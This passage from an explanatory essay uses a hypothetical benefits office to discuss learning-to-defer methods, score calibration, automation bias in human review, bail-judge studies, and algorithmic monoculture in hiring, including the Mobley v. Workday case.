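A computer can't easily learn this rule by counting mistakes. A small adjustment to the model usually changes no answers at all, so the count gives no hint about which way to adjust. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total probability of 1 among the ordinary answers and "defer". If *q*(*y*) is the share it gives the true answer and *q*(defer) the share it gives deferral, the training loss for one case is

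−log *q*(*y*) − **1**{*m* = *y*} · log *q*(defer).

The first term rewards the model for answering correctly, and the second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases that the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this substitute is *consistent*, meaning that minimising it exactly, with no limit on the form of the model, leads to the best rule above.

A simpler method is to train the model alone, estimate how often the expert is right, and give each case to whichever seems more likely to be right. This can waste a simple model's limited capacity on cases the expert will handle. Suppose the officers are excellent with employed claimants and poor with self-employed ones. A simple model trained on everybody may be mediocre on both groups, although the office needs it only for the self-employed. Training the model together with the rule that assigns cases fits the model mainly to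 the cases it will decide.

Joint training needs the true outcomes and a record of what experts decided, and that record is expensive to collect. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that developers can train good systems with substantially fewer expert decisions.

### Reviewers who change during the day

The officer's 10% error rate is unlikely to stay at 10%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

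Mou and colleagues built a system that uses the time and an expert's recent record to decide which cases to defer to the expert. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week, and exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. The system's AUC was 0.837, compared with 0.792 for an ordinary deferral rule. When they replayed the real answers of three people labelling everyday images, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

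A benefits office could adopt this, but human oversight would be weakest at the end of a hard day, because the system takes over an officer's cases when it estimates that she is tired. If it then stops sending her cases, it can't detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues say experts should be able to override the model, and warn that managers could use the accuracy records to monitor staff.

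The deferral rule can also change the reviewer. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that three standard methods deferred a disproportionate share of whichever type of case was rare in the training data. On chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung appeared in about 3% of the training images, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed-lung cases when they deferred about a tenth of all images. In a test on tweets, a type of tweet that the researchers had made rare in the training data made up about 90% of the deferred cases.

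Pesenti and colleagues tested how an uneven pile affects people by asking 226 participants to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Participants whose pile was 90% smooth got 62% of the smooth galaxies right, against 72% for those with an even mix and 79% for those who saw few smooth ones. Further analysis suggested that people expect a mixture and start switching wrongly after a long run of the same answer. The participants were not experts and got no feedback, so officers might do better. Still, if nearly every claim in an officer's queue is overpaid, she may start to doubt correct findings of overpayment. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that their pile may be uneven.

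More elaborate methods don't always beat Chow's rule. Yu and colleagues combined six kinds of evidence to predict when their river model would be wrong. This method had a loss of 0.567 per day, against 0.416 for Chow's rule, even though it ranked the model's errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did (an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869). Missed hot days were penalised so heavily that the decision depended on telling risks of about 1% apart, and the method's probabilities were not accurate enough for that. An office with well-calibrated scores might reasonably start with Chow's rule.

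### Designing the machine for its partner

In the systems described so far, the software chooses which cases to pass to a person. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models the reverse, in which a person looks at a case and either acts or hands it to a machine, which acts without anyone reviewing its choice. The person and the machine each see only part of the information. Cases that look identical to the person form a *human category*, and cases that look identical to the machine form a *machine category*.

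Greenwood and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 16 equally common cases. In the benefits office, the number for each case could be the right monthly deduction in pounds. The officer knows the row from talking to the claimant, while the machine determines the column from the payment records.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C | Pattern D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
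| Household 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Household 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Household 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The loss is the squared difference between the deduction made and the right one. The officer's best choice in each row is the average, so she deducts £12 for households 1, 2 and 4, with an average loss of 272. For household 3 she deducts £40 and is always right. An ordinary machine deducts the column averages of £14, £12, £40 and £10. It does better than the officer on households 1, 2 and 4, so she hands those over and keeps household 3.

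The machine's averages still include household 3, which it never sees in practice. If the designer leaves that row out, the machine deducts 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0. The average losses work out as follows:

| | Machine alone | Officer and machine together |
|---|---|---|
| Best stand-alone machine | 202 | 54.5 |
| Best delegate | 268 | 5.3 |

The delegate performs worse alone than the ordinary machine, but a team with the delegate does about ten times better than a team with the ordinary machine. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the two teams can be arbitrarily large. A buyer who compares products by their stand-alone accuracy could therefore choose the wrong one.

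In symbols, the designer wants to minimise

Σ over *C* of P(*C*) · min{ ℓ_H(*C*), ℓ_M(*C*) },

where *C* runs over the human categories and ℓ_H and ℓ_M are the person's and the machine's average losses in each. The designer has to choose which categories the machine should handle. Adding one changes the machine's best action in every column, and so its loss on all the categories it already had. The designer therefore can't judge the categories one at a time, and 20 of them allow more than a million combinations. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Efficient methods do exist when the person or the machine has only a few pieces of information that the other lacks. They also exist when the right action is the sum of a part the person sees and a part the machine sees, provided that the two kinds of information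 are independent.

A more practical approach is to release a machine, see where people use it, retrain it on those cases and repeat. This process always settles on a design, but not always the best one. In one example with four human categories, it ended with a machine that handled the first and third, while the best machine handled only the fourth and took nearly opposite actions. In simulations with simple linear problems, the method usually came close to the best result.

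A vendor paid by use aims instead to get people to hand over as many cases as possible. Greenwood and colleagues show that a team can perform arbitrarily worse with a machine designed for this than with the best delegate.

The model assumes that people know, for each category of case, whether they or the machine will do better. New officers won't know this, and experienced ones may trust the machine too much or too little. The model also applies when software delegates claims to officers. In that case, the office should train officers on the claims the software will send them rather than on a typical month's claims.

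### When the scores are wrong

All these rules treat the model's score as the true chance of overpayment. Suppose only 85% of claims scored 0.97 are overpaid. The office would then suspend them at an expected cost of £600 each, when a review would have cost £195. But if 70% of claims scored 0.60 are overpaid, the error does no harm, because the office should review those claims either way.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that, in a choice between two actions, a miscalibrated score adds cost only if it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. The loss is then the combined cost of the two errors times the distance between the true rate and the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the combined cost is £5,000. Without review, a claim scored 0.85 with a true rate of 0.60 would cost the office £5,000 × 0.20, or £1,000, more than it should. The office can correct the scores, or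 it can move the threshold if the true rate rises steadily with the score.

Calibration can't separate people who have the same score. Suppose the claims scored 0.85 fall into two equal groups, one certainly overpaid and the other overpaid 70% of the time. The score is right on average, and an office without review would suspend both groups. But suspending the second group would cost £1,200 a claim, while paying it would cost £700. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this variation among claims with the same score *grouping loss*. To reduce it, the office needs a model that can tell the groups apart.

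Scores that are accurate across all claims can also be inaccurate for the subset that reaches a particular stage. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) measured this in an online advertising system that filters candidates before an auction. The same model's average calibration error was between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points when it produced its scores, and about 8 points just before the auction. A benefits office that first filters claims with another check should test its scores again on the claims that remain.

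A language model's apparent confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy. Saketos and colleagues had models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence score. On a set of medical exam questions, when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller 68%. A system that treated agreement as the probability that the answer was right had 20 to 65 times the *regret*, or excess loss over the best possible policy, of the best system that learned from expert reviews.

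Such learning is slow because the system gets feedback on its accuracy only from the cases it defers. If a few early results wrongly make a type of case look safe, the system stops deferring that type and gets no further feedback that could correct the error. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the machine's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. The benefits office could also rely on its random reviews, as long as some cover claims the software would have suspended.

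### Prices that people dispute

The £4,000 for a wrongful suspension is invented, and a real office would struggle to defend any particular figure. Perez-Lebel and colleagues remark that setting these values is a task in itself. The limits depend heavily on it, even if everything else stays the same:

| Price of a wrongful suspension | Pay below | Suspend above |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
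| £1,000 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| £4,000 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| £20,000 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

An office that counted only its own paperwork might put the cost of a wrong suspension at £100. It would then suspend a claim with a 25% chance of overpayment, although three-quarters of such claimants have claimed correctly. At £20,000, the office would pay many more claims without a check, because even a careful officer sometimes suspends the wrong person and each mistake would be expensive.

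Managers can settle some cases without agreeing on one figure for the harm. Yu and colleagues call their river prices illustrative, and vary the cost of a missed hot day from 1 to 500 to see when the results change. If the benefits managers agree only that the harm lies somewhere between £1,000 and £20,000, they can still agree to pay every claim below 0.15, then debate the claims where the choice of price changes the decision. An average price also hides how much the harm varies between claimants.

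Some managers will say that no sum makes up for an eviction. Giving evictions an enormous price doesn't solve the problem. Reviews also lead to some wrongful suspensions, so as the price rises, both limits approach 1 and the office ends up paying nearly every claim, including plain overpayments.

A better way to handle such a harm is to bar the software from taking the action that causes it, as the accountability argument supports for some decisions, and use prices only for what remains. If the software may only pay or defer, the office reviews claims above 0.35, or above 0.50 with the £200 charge for scarce time. If officers then fall behind, the office can pay the claims they can't reach, so the staff shortage causes more overpayments instead of more unchecked suspensions.

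## Whether human review keeps people in charge

If the software may only pay or defer to an officer, the officer makes every decision to suspend payment. But she can lose real authority over those decisions even if nobody changes the rules.

### How a reviewer stops deciding

Psychologists distinguish automation bias from *complacency*, which means failing to check a system because it has usually been right. A complacent officer never opens the payslip attached to a flagged claim. An officer with automation bias opens it, sees that the employer paid two months' wages at once, and suspends the claim anyway. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found that experts were as susceptible as novices, and that practice did not eliminate complacency. A second reviewer may not help either, because people tend to make less effort when they share a monitoring job.

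American immigration officers use a tool that recommends whether to detain people. In June 2017 it stopped recommending release, so it recommended detention much more often. Officers became only slightly more likely to override it, and supervisors overruled more of the officers' decisions to release. Some officers may have taken the change as an instruction from above, in which case they were obeying orders rather than showing automation bias. In either case, review did little to offset a change somebody else had made to the software.

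Time pressure makes checking harder. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025). If five officers at the benefits office each spend 150 hours a month on reviews, they have 45 minutes for each of 1,000 claims. If managers send them 2,500 claims, they have 18 minutes for each, which may not be enough to phone the claimant.

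A reviewer may also lack the information to disagree. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes judges in four Utah counties who made initial bail decisions from files, without a hearing. The file contained the charges and a paragraph or two about the arrest, usually from the arresting officer, and the judge could search online for a criminal history. Neither the defendant nor a lawyer could add anything. Language models create a similar problem when they summarise a long file. Park points out that the summary shapes what reaches the person deciding.

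The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that experienced operators who only monitor an automated process may lose their skills through lack of practice. An officer who spends two years approving suspensions gets little practice at working out a claimant's entitlement from the raw records, and may be unable to do it when the software fails.

Fear of blame can stop an officer from acting on a doubt. Suppose she expects five times as much trouble for paying a flagged claim that turns out to be overpaid as for suspending one that turns out to be correct. If *c* is the chance that the claim is correct, her expected trouble is 5(1 − *c*) if she overrides the flag and *c* if she follows it, so she will override it only when *c* is above 5/6, or about 83%. The office puts the cost of an overpayment at £1,000 and of a wrongful suspension at £4,000. On those figures, paying is better than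 suspending whenever *c* is above 20%.

A natural experiment in Kentucky, where only some bail cases came with an algorithmic recommendation, suggests that judges respond to incentives like these. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright suggests that the advice reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If so, a recommendation can influence a judge without telling her anything new about the defendant.

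Public scrutiny can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests changed little.

### The control problem

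Some writers on AI policy, drawing on human factors (the study of how people work with machines), call this loss of effective supervision the *control problem*. An organisation automates a task because a computer does it faster or better than a person, then asks a person to check the computer's work. That person can't follow the calculation as it happens, struggles to stay alert for more than about half an hour when little goes wrong, and trusts the system more the longer it works well.

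Greater reliability can make human supervision worse. The most dangerous systems are right often enough that people trust them and watch them less closely, but they still make mistakes that matter. People watch a system closely if it often fails, and one that almost never fails hardly needs watching.

Training has not solved the problem, so researchers suggest three alternatives. An organisation can use a tool with obvious weaknesses as one source of advice among several. It can wait for a tool that is far more reliable than people. Or it can divide the decision so that people and software handle separate parts, and the person does not have to monitor the software.

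New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation handled about two million injury claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. In 2018 it planned a system that could accept simple claims but not decline any. All other claims would go to staff, who could then concentrate on the difficult ones.

A growing number of human-factors specialists have concluded that, in high-stakes decisions, a tool should generally not replace a person unless it is *significantly* better than a proficient human at that part of the task. The margin allows for risks that a comparison on past cases can miss, such as unusual claims, a model that becomes out of date and officers who can no longer take over. It also means giving up some accuracy, because an officer who always copies a slightly better tool will make fewer mistakes than she would working alone. The condition concerns only performance, so an office could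 meet it and still have no officer with real authority over suspensions.

### When a less reliable machine works better

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, considers an organisation that can give the final say to a person or an AI. The AI's choices may be closer to what the organisation wants, but the organisation may also need the person to put effort into learning the facts. When it does, it is more likely to give the person authority and to invest less in the AI's reliability. It may even prefer a biased AI, because a person who expects the AI to make a choice she dislikes has more reason to investigate.

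A simplified example for the benefits office shows how better software can lead to more mistakes. Let *r* be the share of the software's recommendations that are right. The officer checks a share *e* of claims and accepts the recommendation on the rest. A check always reveals the right answer. Catching a mistake is worth *b* to her, perhaps because she takes pride in her work or expects an audit, and checking costs her *ke*²/2. Her expected payoff per claim is

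*b*(1 − *r*)*e* − *ke*²/2,

which is highest when *e* = (*b*/*k*)(1 − *r*). The share of claims with an uncorrected mistake is (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*). If *b*/*k* is 4, the results are as follows:

| Software's error rate | Claims checked per 100 | Mistakes left per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 40 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 20 | 4.0 |
| 2% | 8 | 1.8 |

Cutting the software's error rate from 20% to 10% also halves the officer's checking, so the number of uncaught mistakes rises from 4 to 6. Further improvements lower that number, because the software makes so few mistakes that the lack of checking matters less.

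The less reliable software also uses more staff time, with 40 more checks per 100 claims to prevent two mistakes. At £50 a check, it is worth using only if the average mistake costs more than £1,000. It has no advantage if the office can get software with a 2% error rate, or if officers have too little information to find the mistakes.

A better option than choosing worse software would be for the office to keep the software with the 10% error rate and double the value to officers of catching a mistake. Officers would then check 80 of every 100 claims and leave only two mistakes uncaught. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. However, Parasuraman and Manzey cautioned that the evidence was not conclusive.

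### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

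The combination beat both sides when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

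People who are good at a task may also know better when to trust their own judgement. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. The same researchers have since built a self-updating review that uses AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new since the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

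The newer review found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Dividing the work was associated with better results than people alone, and also with better results than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. These comparisons were exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. The review includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it probably under-represents the newest models. If the 2024 pattern still holds, stronger models would tend to widen the gap between people working with AI and the AI alone.

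For the benefits office, a policy of human review can therefore be better than the old manual system and still produce more mistakes than the software alone. The office may accept those extra mistakes to keep a person accountable for each suspension, but it should not assume that review improves accuracy.

### Judges who override the score

Experiments often use volunteers and artificial tasks, but bail judges make real decisions, and they often disagree with algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 54% of the algorithm's recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release, or 18% overall.

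A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, even if she agrees about who is riskiest. To separate preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared how often those defendants missed court or were arrested again with how often this would have happened if the algorithm had released the 85% it rated safest. They estimated what detained defendants would have done by looking at defendants with similar scores whose cases had gone, more or less at random, to judges who released nearly everyone with such scores.

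The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, and nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. The better judges had no more experience than the others and overrode the algorithm about as often.

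Two randomised trials tested how seeing a score affects judges' decisions. In one, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues randomly provided or withheld the Public Safety Assessment in about 1,900 hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge's decision differed from the assessment's recommendation in about 30% of cases when it was withheld and 25% when it was provided, but seeing it did not make the judge more accurate.

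The researchers could not count how many people had to post cash bail needlessly, because nobody knew how those people would have behaved without it. They could still measure the *change* in mistakes. Random assignment gives both groups about the same share of people who would behave well if released without bail, so an extra correct release in one group means one fewer needless demand for bail. Therefore

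change in mistakes = change in wrong releases − change in correct releases.

Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, showing the score raises correct releases from 600 to 615 and wrong releases from 100 to 105. The total number of mistakes then falls by 10, although nobody knows what that total is.

The score alone did worse than the judge at classifying who would miss court or commit a violent crime, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. This seems to conflict with the findings about the 62 judges because the two comparisons treated thresholds differently. The method of Angelova and colleagues did not penalise an algorithm for too strict a threshold, while the Wisconsin comparison used the recommendations as they stood. An algorithm can rank defendants better than most judges and still make bad recommendations if its threshold is wrong. *Experimental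 Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis, also found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

The Utah trial, published in 2026, covered 9,855 first arrests. Imai and colleagues found that judges there were harsher than the recommendations, requiring cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 52.7% of cases when they didn't see the score and 46.1% when they did. As in Wisconsin, seeing the score reduced total disagreement by about six percentage points, but that doesn't show that the decisions improved.

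In *Man and Machine*, a review of the wider evidence, Dyevre (2026) concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges plainly don't approve everything a machine recommends. But they have an independence that a junior benefits officer may lack, and even with the freedom to disagree, most of them did not supervise the algorithm well.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

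*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. It argues that people usually can't do the supervision these policies expect of them. It also argues that the promise of supervision makes flawed systems seem legitimate and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm these systems cause.

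In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the COMPAS risk score in sentencing if they received warnings about its limitations and did not treat it as decisive. If judges can't correct for those limitations, the warnings mainly help to justify using the score. In studies, telling people about automation bias has not reliably reduced it, which gives some reason for concern.

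Green wants institutions, rather than individual reviewers, to provide the main protection. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm in the decision at all, and give evidence that its proposed human oversight works. It could then adopt the algorithm only after democratic public review and approval. The benefits office, for instance, would have to show that officers catch wrongly flagged claims before it could cite their review as a safeguard.

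This puts the burden of proof on the party that controls the records and can run the tests. But it could also delay a tool that is better than the existing process, which may never have had to pass a test. To avoid favouring the old process by default, the office should also measure the mistakes officers make without the software. It could also test its reviewers on closed claims to gather evidence before the software affects anyone's payments.

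Reviewers also add value in some cases. A technical fault sometimes made Allegheny County's child-welfare tool display the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Staff knew what callers had told them, which the tool did not use. The most skilled bail judges also appear to have benefited from extra information.

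These successes weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they support Green's demand for evidence. The court that employed the 62 judges could only have known which of them were improving on its algorithm by measuring their performance.

### How to measure real review

In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) offer a useful test from research done jointly by people and AI. Human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and in practice override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise, the person may be blamed for results she could not control. A benefits office can measure most of these conditions.

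On a sample of claims, the officer should record her own judgement before she sees the score, then her final decision. The office can later check whether the changes she made after seeing the score corrected mistakes or introduced them. It should also record whether she consulted anything the model had not used, such as a conversation with the claimant. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions did not help radiologists make more correct decisions on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient.

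Average time per case can be misleading. Officers who spend 40 minutes on half their claims and 30 seconds on the rest average about 20 minutes. The office should set a realistic minimum time for reading a file and count how many decisions fall below it. It should also compare how long officers take to accept a recommendation with how long they take to override one. If an override requires an extra form and a supervisor's signature, officers have a reason to avoid it even when they notice a mistake.

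Override rates need to be split by whether the software was right. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 claims that the software has flagged for suspension, of which 900 are overpaid and 100 are correct. Each officer overrides 100 flags:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claims released | 90 | 40 |
| Correct claims released | 10 | 60 |
| Result compared with suspending all 1,000 | £50,000 worse | £200,000 better |

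Both officers have an override rate of 10%, but officer B is good at finding the software's mistakes, while officer A does no better than chance. A target for overrides would not distinguish between them, and might encourage officers to reject good recommendations to meet it. To calculate these figures, the office would have to audit a random sample of accepted flags as well as the overrides.

Audits find few mistakes when the software is usually right, so the office can also plant some. It could add closed claims with known outcomes to the queue, each with a wrong recommendation attached, and use a safeguard to keep real payments from changing. Human-factors researchers call these *catch trials*. These trials may also help officers stay alert, because they make the software seem less reliable than it is.

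The office needs to plant enough mistakes to estimate how many real ones an officer misses. If she catches all five planted mistakes in a month, she could still be missing a large share of the real ones. If she catches all 30 over six months, she probably misses less than about 10% of the real ones, provided the planted mistakes resemble them. The planted cases should therefore include unusual claims, and some where the evidence against the flag appears only in a letter or a phone call.

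The office can also copy the Wisconsin trial by hiding the software's recommendation from officers on a random selection of claims. If officers make as many mistakes with the recommendation as without it, seeing it has not improved their decisions. If they make fewer mistakes with it but catch only three of 30 planted errors, the software probably accounts for most of the improvement, and the office should not cite the officers' review as a safeguard against the software's mistakes.

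## Power that builds up across many automated decisions

The benefits office could run all these tests and still not know how many other institutions use the same software on the same people. If an employer, a lender and a landlord all rely on one vendor's score to turn someone down, their three decisions may reflect only one assessment.

### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers each reject half their applicants at a first screening, and one person applies to all ten. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all of them reject her is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If they all use the same model, data and threshold, the first rejection guarantees the other nine, and the chance is 1 in 2. In both cases, each employer's own records show only that it rejected half its applicants.

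*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that it creates a moral problem that doesn't arise with a single employer. They think an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but that applicants have no general right to a sensible selection rule. But if most employers adopt the shoelace rule, some people lose access to much of the job market, and a harm that large needs a justification. An accidental pattern in a model's training data doesn't justify it, and even the model's usefulness to employers may not be enough.

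Creel and Hellman call this harm *systemic exclusion*. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that other researchers call it "outcome homogenization" or "algorithmic blackballing". A model can pass tests of fairness between groups and still reject the same individuals wherever it is used. Buying from different vendors may not help if the vendors all trained their models on similar data. Creel has since proposed that employers add some randomness to their screening.

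The strength of this argument depends on what the institutions are handing out. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that a shared model does not reduce the number of jobs. Suppose 1,000 people apply to all ten employers, each employer has 50 jobs, and each screen passes half the applicants. With independent screening, about 999 people pass at least one screen, but 500 still end up without a job because there are only 500 jobs. A shared model passes only 500 people, which changes who ends up without a job but leaves the number at 500.

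Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that separate algorithms would spread unemployment more evenly over time. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. If each firm hires one person, B is left out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again.

Their reply is convincing for jobs but doesn't apply to benefits, because an agency has no fixed number of claims to pay. Suppose three agencies separately pay a person's living costs, rent and childcare, and each wrongly suspends 8% of correct claimants. If their errors are independent, about 1 in 2,000 of the people who claim correctly from all three will lose all three payments. If the agencies share a score with the same error rate, 8% of them will, even though the total number of wrongful suspensions is the same.

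### When a better algorithm gives worse results

Monoculture can also hurt the institutions that choose it. Hedden and Raghavan describe a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in which two firms each hire one person, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own algorithm or a more accurate shared one. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can have good reason to choose the shared algorithm and still hire worse people on average than if both had kept their own.

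A small example shows how. Three candidates are worth £20,000, £10,000 and nothing to either firm. Each firm's own algorithm ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared one does so 60% of the time. (Each extra pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking 0.5 times as likely with a firm's own algorithm and 0.46 times as likely with the shared one.) A firm's average gain is then:

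| | Other firm uses its own | Other firm uses the shared one |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own | £12,415 | £12,288 |
| Firm uses the shared one | £12,766 | £12,358 |

Each firm gains by switching to the shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both switch, each gains £57 less than if neither had switched. The firm that hires second has to take the shared algorithm's second choice, whereas an independent ranking might have caught a mistake in the algorithm's ranking.

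The loss is small here, and Hedden and Raghavan cite later work showing that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach when they choose their algorithms freely. A shared algorithm can also do better than separate ones if it averages their estimates. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm performed best, separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last. But somebody would have to pay to collect the separate estimates, which may defeat the purpose of sharing.

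### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when one vendor, pymetrics, screens applicants for many employers. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, which the paper counts as rejections because employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

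Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, also more than independent decisions would produce. Most of these applicants faced different models, but pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one poor set of results could count against an applicant throughout that time.

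Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. But the earlier researchers had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak applicant would get many rejections even from employers that shared no model. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' ability, so they can't tell how much of the pattern comes from mistaken rejections.

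The researchers also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, but people don't apply for every job. When the simulated applicants applied only to positions connected to their real choices through shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to have less than a 0.1% chance of being rejected everywhere. If the models' decisions had been independent, they would have needed ten.

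### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is now considering whether a vendor can be liable for this kind of screening. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software employers use to manage applications, and was rejected every time. He alleges that Workday's tools include pymetrics and that they discriminated by race, age and disability. His main legal theory is *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

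In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) treated Workday's alleged scoring and screening as one policy that affected them all, even if employers gave the recommendations different weight. At that stage, Mobley needed only plausible allegations.

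The case has since survived several challenges. In March 2026, Lin held that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). In June she allowed claims under California law, reasoning that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in the decisions, whether or not its customers were liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July she refused permission for an early appeal (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

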